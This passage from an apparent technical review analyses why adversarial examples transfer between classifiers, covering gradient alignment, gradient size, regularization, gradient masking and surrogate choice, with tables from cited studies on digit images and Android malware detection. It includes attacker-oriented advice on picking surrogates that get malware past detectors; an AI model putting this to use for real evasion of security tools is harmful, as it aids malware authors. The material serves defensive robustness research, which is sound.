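R and transfer could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how noisy the models are. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, tested the effect of the angle between gradients more directly by controlling it. They trained pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on all ten MNIST digits, with an extra training step that pushed the two networks' gradients towards a chosen angle. They used the gradient of the probability assigned to the correct class, which they call the input-output Jacobian. When the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, the cosine between two of these gradients equals R.

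Adam and colleagues also trained both networks in a pair to have gradients of similar size, so that size would not confuse the comparison. They then attacked the whole test set for 20 pairs at each angle. One attack took repeated steps along the sign of the gradient with an ℓ∞ budget of 1, an unusually large budget that on a scale from 0 to 1 lets any pixel take any value. The other was a high-confidence version of the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The ranges below cover transfer in the two directions:

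| Training goal for the gradients | Transfer, sign attack | Transfer, high-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27–31% | 4–5% |
| Parallel | 72–74% | 69–70% |
| Perpendicular | 12–13% | 2% |
| Opposite | 44–49% | 46–49% |

When networks were trained without a target for the angle between their gradients, the average cosine was 0.21. Training for perpendicular gradients lowered it to 0.002 and cut transfer by about half, while test accuracy fell only from about 99.1% to 98.9%. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported a similar contrast using eight pairs of LeNets at each angle, with median transfer of about 92% for parallel gradients and 17% for perpendicular ones. These results are better evidence that the angle affects transfer than a correlation would be, although training for an angle may also change other properties of the networks.

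The last row of the table contradicts the linear prediction. Adam and colleagues got the average cosine down to about −0.9, so an attack on one network should have made the other more confident in the correct answer. Instead, transfer was higher than between ordinary networks. They suggest that the gradients were not exactly opposite, or that an attack might climb over a peak in the other network's confidence and come down on the far side. The first suggestion doesn't explain the result, because the linear prediction is still that the attack backfires at −0.9. Most images were close to that average, since the reported standard deviation across images is less than 0.01, though they mention a few images far from the intended angle. The second suggestion fits the very large budget, because R describes the slope at the original image and these attacks went far beyond the region where that slope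 applies.

In a separate experiment on gradient size, Adam and colleagues paired a network trained to have a gradient size of 0.1 with others trained to have sizes from 0.5 to 7. Both networks in each pair started from the same initial weights. When the second network's gradient size was 0.5, about 82% of attacks transferred in each direction. When it was 7, 77% of attacks built on the small-gradient network transferred, but only 14% of those built on the large-gradient network did. A quadratic function of the second network's gradient size fitted this drop with an R² of 0.93.

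Adam and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to gradient size, and its direction agrees with ε·S·R, since the target with larger gradients is easier to fool. But the success rate that fell from 82% to 14% was for attacks on the network whose gradient size stayed at 0.1, so S can't have caused the fall. Attacks on the other network became slightly less successful even though its gradients grew fourteenfold. The large-gradient networks probably became worse surrogates, through lower alignment or more curvature, but Adam and colleagues left cosine out of this experiment, reasoning that it is the same in both directions. They call size and cosine together a reliable predictor of transfer, but they varied the two separately and never tested a formula that combined them.

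### Large image networks with almost perpendicular gradients

An older result raises the same difficulty for networks that were not trained to have unusual gradients. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For 100 images that all five classified correctly, the average cosine between the gradients of any two networks was close to zero.

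Liu and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular, yet attacks transferred easily. They took a single step along one network's gradient, the same attack used to derive ε·S·R, and the other networks misclassified between 75% and 93% of the resulting images. They also plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one example image and found that these aligned. Demontis and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as earlier evidence that gradients align between models with transferable attacks.

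Step size explains part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues measured it as the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and used steps of about 23. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the network an attack was built on. If the boundary is at most 2 away, an R of 2/23, or about 0.09, is enough for a step of 23 to transfer under the linear rule. An R that small could easily be mistaken for no alignment, but it is well above chance. In an image with 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.03 would be ten times the chance level. The changes below 2 transferred poorly, as expected with low alignment, and random noise transferred much worse than the attacks.

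Curvature mattered too. Liu and colleagues also moved the example image in the opposite direction, which at first makes the correct answer more likely. They still reached the networks' boundaries much sooner than along a random direction, because the gradient changed sharply along the way. This is the same kind of failure as with the LeNets trained to have opposite gradients. The sign of R matters a great deal near the original image, but after a large step the attack may succeed whichever direction it started in.

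The exact rise in the target's loss depends on its gradient along the whole path. If the attacker's total change is δ and g(x + tδ) is the target's gradient after a fraction t of the straight line from the original input,

Δℓ = ∫₀¹ δ·g(x + tδ) dt.

Using R at the clean input treats the gradient as constant along that line. Anyone with access to the target can sample its gradient at, say, ten points along the line to see where this approximation is inaccurate. If the cosine between δ and the target's gradient starts near zero and then rises, R at the clean input understated the threat.

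### Estimating alignment without the target

A transfer attacker can't compute R because it requires the target's gradient. Instead, the attacker can train or download stand-in targets, which are models that represent what the real target might be. The attacker builds attacks on each surrogate, tries them on every stand-in and chooses the surrogate whose attacks transfer best. Liu and colleagues used stand-ins to test attacks built against several networks at once, leaving out each of their five networks in turn and treating it as the unknown target.

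The stand-ins need different training data from the surrogate. Two linear SVMs with the same settings and training set have the same weights, so reusing the surrogate's data would give R = 1. When Demontis and colleagues trained two high-complexity linear SVMs on separate sets of digits, R was 0.14. An attacker with little data can split it at random several times, train a surrogate and stand-ins on separate parts each time, and see how much the results vary.

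R is still useful for narrowing down a long list of candidates, since it requires only one gradient per model and input, and no attack. For the final choice, it is better to run the attack on the stand-ins at the intended budget, because the resulting error rate reflects the effects of curvature, feature limits and repeated steps. Success on the surrogate is a poor substitute for this test. In the transfer-attack benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a single-step attack fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate on 49% of images and VGG-16 on 55%. A ten-step version fooled the surrogate on nearly 100% of images but VGG-16 on only 37%.

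The benchmark also shows why testing on one stand-in for the target isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on seven other networks and five defences, using 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. PI-FGSM, which passes excess changes on to neighbouring pixels, fooled VGG-16 on 75% of images and Swin, a vision transformer, on 21%. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, fooled VGG-16 on 71% and Swin on 54%. Someone who tested only on VGG-16 would have chosen PI-FGSM, which fooled Swin less than half as often as VMI-FGSM did. If the target's type is unknown, the stand-ins should include different architectures, and the attacker should look at the worst result as well as the average.

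An attacker who can query the target's scores can estimate S·R directly with two queries. Let u be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1. The attacker submits x and x + hu, for some small h, and divides the difference in the target's loss by h. The result is approximately g·u, which equals S·R. This product determines the first-order rise in loss, but separating R from S would require the rest of the target's gradient. The product has the same weakness as R for large steps.

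An auditor working for the target's owner has access to the target and can measure R, gradient size and white-box error directly, but doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use. The auditor therefore needs a varied set of surrogates, trained on data that an outsider could plausibly collect, and should report the highest transfer error among them at each budget. Low R with all of them is only weak evidence that attacks won't transfer, because Liu and colleagues found low R between networks that shared most of their mistakes under attack.

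## Why strongly regularized targets resist attack, and what this costs in accuracy

The owner of a target can't choose the attacker's surrogate but can choose how to train the target, which affects its gradient size S. In the product ε·S·R, halving S halves the rise in loss from any attack if R stays the same. Demontis and colleagues therefore advise regularizing targets strongly. Their white-box experiments support this advice well, but their transfer experiments support it less well because R also changes.

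### How regularization shrinks the gradient

In a linear classifier, the input gradient is the weight vector, up to its sign, so a penalty on the weights lowers S directly. In an RBF SVM, each training point adds a bump to the score, and C caps the bump's coefficient αᵢ. The steepest slope of a bump is αᵢ√(2γ/e). With γ = 0.01, lowering C from 100 to 1 lowers the steepest slope a single training point can contribute from about 8.6 to 0.086. The gradient of the whole model need not fall by the same factor, because the bumps overlap and many of the αᵢ may have been well below the higher cap.

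A ReLU network passes the input through each layer's weights in turn, so in a network with three layers of weights and no constant terms, halving every weight divides both the score and its gradient by eight. Weight decay pushes the weights toward zero during training. When Demontis and colleagues trained their digit network with increasing amounts of weight decay, its average S on the test images fell, and so did its error under attack.

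### White-box attacks and transferred attacks

For every learning algorithm, the simpler model had a smaller S and a lower error under white-box attack, at ε = 1 on the digits and with five added features on the Android apps. Demontis and colleagues compared each pair of models with a binomial test over ten random splits of the data, and every p-value was below 0.01. A p-value that low means the more complex model did worse in all ten splits, since nine out of ten would give p = 0.02.

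Those tests don't cover transferred attacks, so the table below shows the published transfer results for digits at ε = 1, averaged over all ten surrogates. Each cell gives the result for the more complex target first, then the simpler one.

| Target | White-box error | Mean transfer error | Mean R with the surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% → 19% | 18% → 9% | 0.24 → 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 89% → 60% | 16% → 14% | 0.31 → 0.46 |
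| Ridge | 100% → 83% | 14% → 12% | 0.22 → 0.40 |
| RBF SVM | 17% → 10% | 5% → 5% | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Neural network | 31% → 21% | 8% → 9% | 0.50 → 0.57 |

Regularizing the linear SVM cut its white-box error by 77 percentage points but its mean transfer error by only 9. The last column suggests that this is because the simpler target's gradients are smaller but better aligned with those of the surrogates. The smaller gradient size (S) weakens the attack, but the better alignment (R) helps it transfer. The complex SVM is extremely fragile, but its weak directions are specific to its training sample, so attacks built on most surrogates miss them. For the RBF SVM and the neural network, the two effects roughly cancel at this budget.

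Regularization increases the budget an attacker needs, but an attacker with a large enough budget still succeeds. At ε = 2, regularization lowered the mean transfer error from 56% to 40% for the linear SVM, from 43% to 37% for the neural network and from 31% to 27% for the RBF SVM. At ε = 5, attacks built on the low-complexity linear SVM fooled all ten of these targets on practically every image.

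On the apps, the linear SVM benefited more from regularization. With five added features, its mean evasion rate under transferred attacks fell from 54% to 17%. But a defender has to expect attackers to choose their surrogate well. With 30 added features, attacks built on the best surrogate got 99% of the malware past the complex SVM and 90% past the simple one.

### Doubling the weights doubles S and changes no decision

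In the earlier two-feature example, the target has weights (3, 4), and both S and the input's score are 5. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) raises both to 10, but the boundary stays where it was, and so does the input's distance from it. The attack now raises the loss twice as fast, but it has to raise it twice as far. For a linear model,

budget needed by a white-box attacker = y f(x) / S.

The numerator, y f(x), is the margin by which the score favours the right answer. S is informative only in relation to it.

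This is why S can't rank models from different learning algorithms, which scale their scores differently. The SVM loss stops falling once a correct score reaches 1, and ridge regression fits every score to +1 or −1. The logistic regression loss keeps falling slightly as correct scores grow, so only the penalty on the weights limits them. In the digit experiment, the complex logistic regression had the largest S, yet a white-box attack fooled it on 89% of the images, compared with 96% for the complex linear SVM and 100% for complex ridge.

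The choice of loss can reverse the effect of scale. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling a network's weights also changes the cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimize in training. For two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the size of its input gradient for a linear model is ‖w‖ / (1 + exp(y f(x))). In the example above, doubling the weights doubles S under the loss −y f(x), but under cross-entropy it reduces S from 0.033 to 0.00045, a factor of about 74.

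Scale can distort comparisons within one algorithm too, because regularization usually shrinks the margins along with the gradients. *Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (2020) contains a useful example. It gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's outputs can change with the input, for small networks trained at two levels of weight decay. It also gives their margins and, from the two together, the ℓ₂ change that is certain to be safe. Multiplying the weight decay by ten had these effects on MNIST and on KMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten Japanese characters:

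| Data | Lipschitz constant | Median margin | Median safe change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 1.08 | 97.2% → 95.5% |
| KMNIST | 0.95 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 85.6% → 80.5% |

The fall in the Lipschitz constant alone would have doubled the safe change on MNIST and increased it by a factor of 2.3 on KMNIST. Because the margins also shrank, the safe change grew by a factor of only 1.55 on MNIST and 1.37 on KMNIST. Much of the fall in sensitivity was therefore a change in the scale of the model's outputs.

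So a smaller S within one algorithm is weak evidence of safety by itself. The white-box errors are better evidence. Rescaling a linear model changes neither the boundary nor the direction of the attack, so it can't have produced the fall from 96% to 19%. Demontis and colleagues also show the smallest change that evades each SVM for two example digits, a measure that doesn't depend on scale. Lowering the complexity of the linear SVM raised it from 0.45 to 1.7 on one digit and from 0.95 to 2.35 on the other. For the RBF SVM, it rose only from 0.85 to 1.1 and from 2.65 to 2.9.

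### Why a penalty on the weights moves the boundary

If the length of the weight vector has no effect on a linear classifier's decisions, it may seem odd that penalizing it helps. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain that the length matters during training because it determines which training points the loss pays for. A linear SVM minimizes the hinge loss, which for a point at signed distance d from the boundary is

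max(1 − ‖w‖ d, 0).

Suppose a correctly classified point is at distance 0.5 from the boundary. If ‖w‖ = 10, its loss is already zero, so moving the boundary farther away doesn't lower it. Only points on the wrong side of the boundary or within 0.1 of it add to the loss, so training tilts the boundary to fit a few difficult examples. If a strong penalty holds ‖w‖ at 0.1, the loss at distance 0.5 is 0.95, and moving the boundary to a distance of 0.6 lowers it to 0.94. Every point within a distance of 10 now affects the boundary's position, and training in effect maximizes the average distance between the data and the boundary.

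For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin show that this average distance is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where i and j are the means of the two classes and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the means. Strong regularization turns the weight vector towards that line. Different samples of the same data have similar class means, so this also fits the higher R of the regularized targets: they end up near a direction that other models find too.

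The type of penalty should suit the attacker's norm. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) compares penalties on the squared and absolute values of the weights, and finds that penalizing the absolute values affects a linear model much as training on ℓ∞ attacks does. This is because the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, so the S that an ℓ∞ attacker exploits is the sum of the absolute weights.

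### Random forests as targets

On the digits, random forests were by far the easiest targets for small transferred attacks. At ε = 1, these attacks fooled the forests about half the time, while no other target had a mean error above 18%. This happened even though a random forest has S = 0 almost everywhere, which taken literally would mean that no small attack could succeed.

Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a change no one would notice, and the classification changed from 9 to 8. Such thresholds are common because the training algorithm picks them from values that occur in the data. If a pixel is mostly black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can end up very close to black or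 white. An ℓ₂ attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree.

Limiting the depth of the trees to eight didn't help. The mean error was 51%, compared with 49% with no limit. Attacks built on the low-complexity linear SVM made the forests misclassify about 54% of images at ε = 1 and still only 74% at ε = 5. One possible reason for the plateau near 50% is that a threshold just above black is easy to cross in only one direction, so small changes turn 9s into 8s much more readily than 8s into 9s.

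On the Android apps, the forests were the most robust targets. They missed 5% of the malware before the attack, and between 2% and 15% after attackers had added 30 features. The complex linear SVM missed between 52% and 99% in the same test. The ℓ₁ budget lets the attacker change only a few of the 5,000 features, so most trees use none of the changed features. The features are also binary, so crossing any threshold uses a full unit of the budget.

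This robustness holds for attacks computed on other kinds of model. Demontis and colleagues mention more complex attacks designed for trees, but their experiments did not include any.

### Small gradients that hide a weakness

Forests are an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients make it look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking as the failure of the local gradient to point usefully towards the nearest inputs that fool the model. The defence it examines had a spiky loss surface where gradient-following attacks would get stuck. Plotting the loss around an input was enough to reveal the problem.

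Scale alone can also cause masking. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a trained text classifier and divided its raw scores by a very small number before converting them to probabilities. This raised its confidence in every answer to nearly 100% without changing any answer. On a set of film reviews, its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89%, but its accuracy rose from 18% to 54% under a word-swapping attack and from 20% to 66% under an attack that alters characters. These attacks search for changes that lower the model's confidence, and with confidence stuck near 100%, they couldn't identify which changes were helping. Restoring normal confidence removed most of the apparent gain.

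This can also happen by accident. Raina and colleagues found that some training methods that normalize gradients also produce extremely confident models, which creates a similar illusion of robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, found models so confident that rounding in the computer's arithmetic made their gradients zero. A different loss function avoided this.

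Large image networks show the effect on individual inputs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A ten-step gradient attack failed on only 0.25% of them, about 25 images. The average gradient size was 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, fooled the network on every image that had withstood the first attack.

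This kind of masking gives no protection against transfer, because a transfer attacker never uses the target's gradient. Transferred attacks are therefore a useful check on a small S. If they do more damage than the white-box attack at the same budget, the white-box attack has failed to find the most damaging inputs. Among the ten targets with usable gradients in the 2019 experiments, no transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack when both models had full training sets, so there is no sign that masking explains the advantage of the simpler models.

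### Training the target to have small gradients

Weight decay lowers S indirectly. A defender can also lower it directly by adding the size of the input gradient to the training loss as a penalty. Double backpropagation did this in 1991, before research on evasion attacks began, to help networks generalize. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu and Huang, 2015) proposed a family of such penalties as a defence. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested one specifically against transferred attacks. The penalized networks resisted attacks built on all of the paper's other models, across several datasets and architectures.

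Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed how this penalty relates to adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. Suppose the training loss is the average of the loss on the original input and the loss after a white-box attack with budget ε. For small ε,

½ [ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2) ‖g‖_q.

So training on small attacks is roughly the same as penalizing S, with the norm dual to the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the two approaches gave nearly identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. Whether the penalty used the ℓ₁ or the ℓ₂ norm of the gradient also made little difference. Both norms were much higher on test images than on training images, so anyone measuring S should use data the model has not seen.

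Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attributed the large S of ordinary image networks to the number of inputs. A unit with d inputs normally starts training with weights of about 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack moves every input by ε in the worst direction, which changes the output by about d × ε/√d = ε√d. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies d by 64, and so multiplies this change by 8. They tested this by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images, which adds no information. The gradients of the trained networks grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy on unattacked images stayed the same.

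Regularization can counteract this growth. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports an experiment with images enlarged from 28 to 112 pixels a side. Without weight decay, accuracy under a perturbation of ε = 0.1 was a tenth as high on the larger images as on the small ones. With weight decay chosen to suit the number of pixels, accuracy was the same at both sizes. The cause of the growth is still disputed. Tanay and Griffin argue that vulnerability comes from a boundary close to the data, whatever the dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) confirms across many architectures that attacks get easier as images get larger, but leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

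For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues largely closed the gap on ImageNet with a Swin vision transformer. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |

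The gradient penalty needed about 63% of the computing time of adversarial training. Its success depended on the network's activation function, the operation applied to each unit's output. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached 7% accuracy under attack, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 17%. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function called GeLU raised accuracy under attack to 30% and ordinary accuracy to 60%. Minimizing a gradient penalty requires computing how the gradient itself changes, and in a ReLU network the gradient changes in jumps. This may explain many of the earlier disappointing results.

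*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that the penalty smooths the model's response for a given label but can leave it reliant on fragile features specific to that class, so some of the robustness may be spurious. This is a reasonable worry about any defence tested only with weak attacks, but it is less of a concern for the ImageNet result, because AutoAttack combines several attacks, including some that don't use gradients. The result comes from direct attacks on the target, but it also applies to transfer. A white-box attacker with the same budget could make any change found using a surrogate, so if AutoAttack came close to the worst case, accuracy under transferred attacks can't be much below 51.6%.

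Gradient size explains only part of this resistance. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network so that its gradients concentrated on the edges in each image, without penalizing their size. The network kept 35% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for ordinary training.

### The cost in accuracy

The two models in each 2019 pair had similar test accuracy, so the results show how much regularization helps when it barely reduces accuracy. On the digits, every model had an error between 1% and 3% before the attack, and only the neural network did worse when simplified, with its error rising from 1% to 2%. We can infer little from this about still stronger regularization, and Demontis and colleagues warn defenders to choose models that still perform well on the original task.

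For every pair of MNIST digits, Tanay and Griffin trained 81 linear SVMs whose regularization parameter varied by a factor of 100 million. Training error was lowest with weak regularization, the average distance to the boundary was greatest with strong regularization, and test error was lowest in between. Up to that point, stronger regularization improves both accuracy and robustness. Beyond it, the model underfits, and test error rises as the distance grows. With the strongest regularization, some of the SVMs also placed the boundary badly between the classes and made many errors.

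Neural networks show a similar pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could strengthen the regularization considerably before accuracy dropped, but then it dropped quickly. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still raise test accuracy, but it severely damaged robustness. On ImageNet, they gained no robustness without losing accuracy, and the gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised accuracy under attack by another 0.9 points and lowered accuracy without an attack by about 1.5 points.

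The loss of accuracy is clearer in the Android results than in the digit results. The table gives the share of malware that each detector missed, again with the more complex model first. The attacks added five features, and the last column is the mean over the ten surrogates.

| Detector | No attack | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 13% → 12% | 98% → 27% | 54% → 17% |
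| Logistic regression | 7% → 7% | 84% → 57% | 31% → 23% |
| Ridge | 8% → 8% | 99% → 34% | 18% → 13% |
| RBF SVM | 5% → 8% | 49% → 17% | 9% → 11% |
| Neural network | 5% → 11% | 57% → 35% | 19% → 19% |

For the three linear detectors, the simpler setting was at least as good in every column. The simpler neural network missed more than twice as much ordinary malware as the complex one, so which network is better depends on how much of the malware has been altered to evade detection. If a share q comes from white-box attackers and the rest is unaltered, the complex network misses 5% + 52%·q of the total and the simple one misses 11% + 24%·q. The simple network is better only if q is above about 21%. Against transferred attacks with five added features, it has no advantage at any q. With 30 added features, the mean miss rates under transferred attacks were 73% for the complex network and 61%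 for the simple one, so the simple network is better only if more than about a third of the malware is altered.

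## Why strongly regularized classifiers make better surrogates

Regularization also helps attackers, since Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transfer better from a strongly regularized surrogate than from a weakly regularized one of the same kind. They explain this mainly by the shape of the loss, which in a flexible surrogate has peaks that other models don't share. Their results support using a strongly regularized surrogate, especially on the digit data, but suggest that the direction of the gradient matters more than the peaks.

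### How an attack gets stuck on a flexible surrogate

An attack on a flexible surrogate may stop at a small peak that comes from the surrogate's training sample and that the target lacks. Regularization can prevent this, as a simple example shows.

Suppose the target's loss is −1 + t, where t is the distance the attacker has moved along one feature, so the attack succeeds once t passes 1. A flexible surrogate learns the same trend plus a wave caused by its training sample, and its loss is −1 + t + sin(4t). An attack that increases this loss in small steps stops at the first peak, where t is about 0.46. The surrogate's loss there is 0.42, so it misclassifies the input, but the target's loss is −0.54 and it still classifies the input correctly. In a second flexible model trained on other data, the wave might be upside down, and the loss at the same point would be −1.51.

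If regularization shrinks the surrogate's wave to a fifth of its height, the slope of its loss becomes 1 + 0.8 cos(4t). This slope never falls below 0.2, so the attack keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of budget. With a budget of 3, it raises the target's loss to 2 and the loss of either flexible model to at least 1, so all of them make a mistake.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors, recommends using a smoother surrogate if directly maximizing the target's own loss works poorly, even when the attacker knows the target model.

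### The gain was largest where there are no peaks

The table gives the mean error rate over all twelve targets for attacks built on each surrogate, with the more complex surrogate first. For the apps, the error rate is the evasion rate.

| Surrogate | Digits, ε = 1 | Digits, ε = 2 | Digits, ε = 5 | Apps, 5 features | Apps, 10 features | Apps, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 12% → 23% | 22% → 69% | 73% → 96% | 14% → 20% | 24% → 34% | 43% → 62% |
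| Logistic regression | 14% → 18% | 31% → 51% | 82% → 92% | 20% → 23% | 31% → 35% | 53% → 64% |
| Ridge | 12% → 16% | 21% → 43% | 64% → 86% | 15% → 19% | 18% → 28% | 25% → 44% |
| RBF SVM | 19% → 22% | 57% → 68% | 94% → 96% | 15% → 19% | 24% → 34% | 51% → 62% |
| Neural network | 19% → 21% | 56% → 66% | 94% → 95% | 21% → 21% | 35% → 35% | 58% → 62% |

On the digits, the simpler surrogate had the higher mean at every budget. At ε = 1, it was also at least as good against each of the twelve targets. The means at ε = 1 understate the difference because they include the two random forests, which misclassified about half the images whichever surrogate the attacker used. Without the forests, the linear SVM's mean rate is 5% for the more complex surrogate and 17% for the simpler one.

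Demontis and colleagues ran the same binomial tests on surrogates as on targets. On the digits at ε = 1, the simpler surrogate did better on all ten splits for every algorithm. On the apps with 30 added features, it did better on nine of ten splits for logistic regression and the neural network, and on all ten for the other algorithms. They did not report tests for smaller budgets on the apps, where the two networks were tied.

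On the digits at ε = 2, the three linear surrogates gained the most: 47 percentage points for the SVM, 22 for ridge and 20 for logistic regression. The RBF SVM gained 11 points and the neural network 10. The explanation based on peaks can't apply to linear surrogates, so it doesn't account for the largest gains. Even the RBF SVM was probably less bumpy than the explanation requires. With γ = 0.01, the bump around a training point is steepest at a distance of about 7, beyond the largest budget of 5.

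For linear surrogates, regularization must help through better alignment, and the published values of R are consistent with this. Averaged over the ten targets with usable gradients, R was 0.25 for the complex linear SVM and 0.60 for the simple one. Ranking all ten surrogates by this average gives the same order as ranking them by mean transfer rate at ε = 2.

### Attacks that take only one step

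If optimizing toward maxima specific to the surrogate hurts transfer, attacks that optimize less thoroughly might transfer better. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. In object recognition, a single step along the sign of the gradient caused misclassification about 7 percentage points more often than the usual multi-step version. But the multi-step attack usually produces a perturbation with a smaller ℓ₂ norm, even with the same ℓ∞ budget, and they found that the ℓ₂ norm was strongly correlated with transfer.

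In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for Windows malware, with a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest as the target. The target's error rate peaked at 53% under the single-step attack and 45% under a ten-step attack. They concluded that the ten-step attack overfits the surrogate.

The ten-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 made changes about as long as those of the single-step attack with a budget of 0.15, but the error rate was 45% for the ten-step attack and 53% for the single-step attack. Length therefore can't explain the whole difference. However, a single step moves every feature by the full budget and may cross more of the forest's thresholds. The experiment also used only one surrogate and one random seed.

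### Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data

A steady surrogate should need less data, because its gradient depends less on which examples the attacker happened to collect. Demontis and colleagues tested this by retraining every surrogate on 20% of the surrogate data, which for the digits was 1,180 images. These are the mean transfer rates on the digits at ε = 2:

| Surrogate | Complex, 1,180 images | Complex, 5,900 images | Simple, 1,180 images | Simple, 5,900 images |
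|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41% | 22% | 64% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 51% | 31% | 57% | 51% |
| Ridge | 18% | 21% | 39% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 57% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| Neural network | 55% | 56% | 58% | 66% |

The simple surrogates lost at most 8 points, and logistic regression gained 6. On the apps with 30 added features, the loss was 2 to 5 points. An attacker can therefore do considerable damage with a small sample and no queries, as Biggio and colleagues had found with PDF files.

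The complex linear SVM transferred almost twice as well with a fifth of the data. A likely reason is that C multiplies the sum of the training errors, which is smaller with less data, while the penalty on the weights stays the same. Using a fifth of the data is therefore roughly like dividing C by five, which strengthens regularization. This would also explain why both logistic regressions improved. An attacker who collects more data without changing C may end up with a worse surrogate.

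### Larger perturbations and small budgets

An attack has to change an input more to fool a simple surrogate than a complex one. For one of the earlier example digits, fooling the simple linear SVM took a change of 1.7, compared with 0.45 for the complex one. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to complex models having peaks closer to the starting point, although for a linear SVM the only possible reason is that the complex model's decision boundary is closer.

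An attacker with a small budget may still do better with the simple surrogate, because the budget needed to fool the target differs from the budget needed to fool the surrogate. When the complex linear SVM is the target for that digit, the earlier rule for linear models gives the required budget as the distance to the target's boundary, about 0.45, divided by R. With the simple surrogate, R averaged 0.32, so the attacker needs a budget of about 1.4. With another copy of the complex SVM as the surrogate, R averaged 0.14, so the attacker needs about 3.2. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 could therefore use the simple surrogate to craft an attack that fools the target, even though the same attack fails on the surrogate.

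The error rates show the same pattern on a larger scale. At ε = 1, white-box attacks fooled the simple linear SVM on 19% of the images, while attacks built on the simple SVM fooled the complex one on 28%. An attacker who submitted only the inputs that had fooled the surrogate would miss some that fool the target.

On the apps, the best choice with a small budget depends on the target. With ten added features, the two neural networks had the same mean transfer rate of 35%, but they succeeded against different detectors:

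| Target | Attacks built on the complex network | Attacks built on the simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, complex | 85% | 68% |
| Logistic regression, complex | 74% | 62% |
| Linear SVM, simple | 26% | 33% |
| Neural network, simple | 33% | 50% |

R predicts this pattern. For nine of the ten targets with usable gradients, the network with the higher R also had the higher evasion rate, and for the tenth the rates were equal. An attacker with reason to think that a malware detector is weakly regularized might therefore do better with a weakly regularized surrogate, at least until the budget is large enough for either surrogate to succeed. V can't guide this choice because it depends only on the surrogate and so is the same for every target.

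### Loss variability mixes scale with instability

Demontis and colleagues estimated V for each digit surrogate from ten training sets and plotted it against the mean transfer rate at ε = 1. V ranged from roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the surrogate with the higher V in each pair had the lower transfer rate. They reported similar results for the apps. The evidence for V is modest because it comes from five pairs of models on each dataset, and they gave no correlation coefficient for V, though they gave one for R. Regularization also changed both V and R, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

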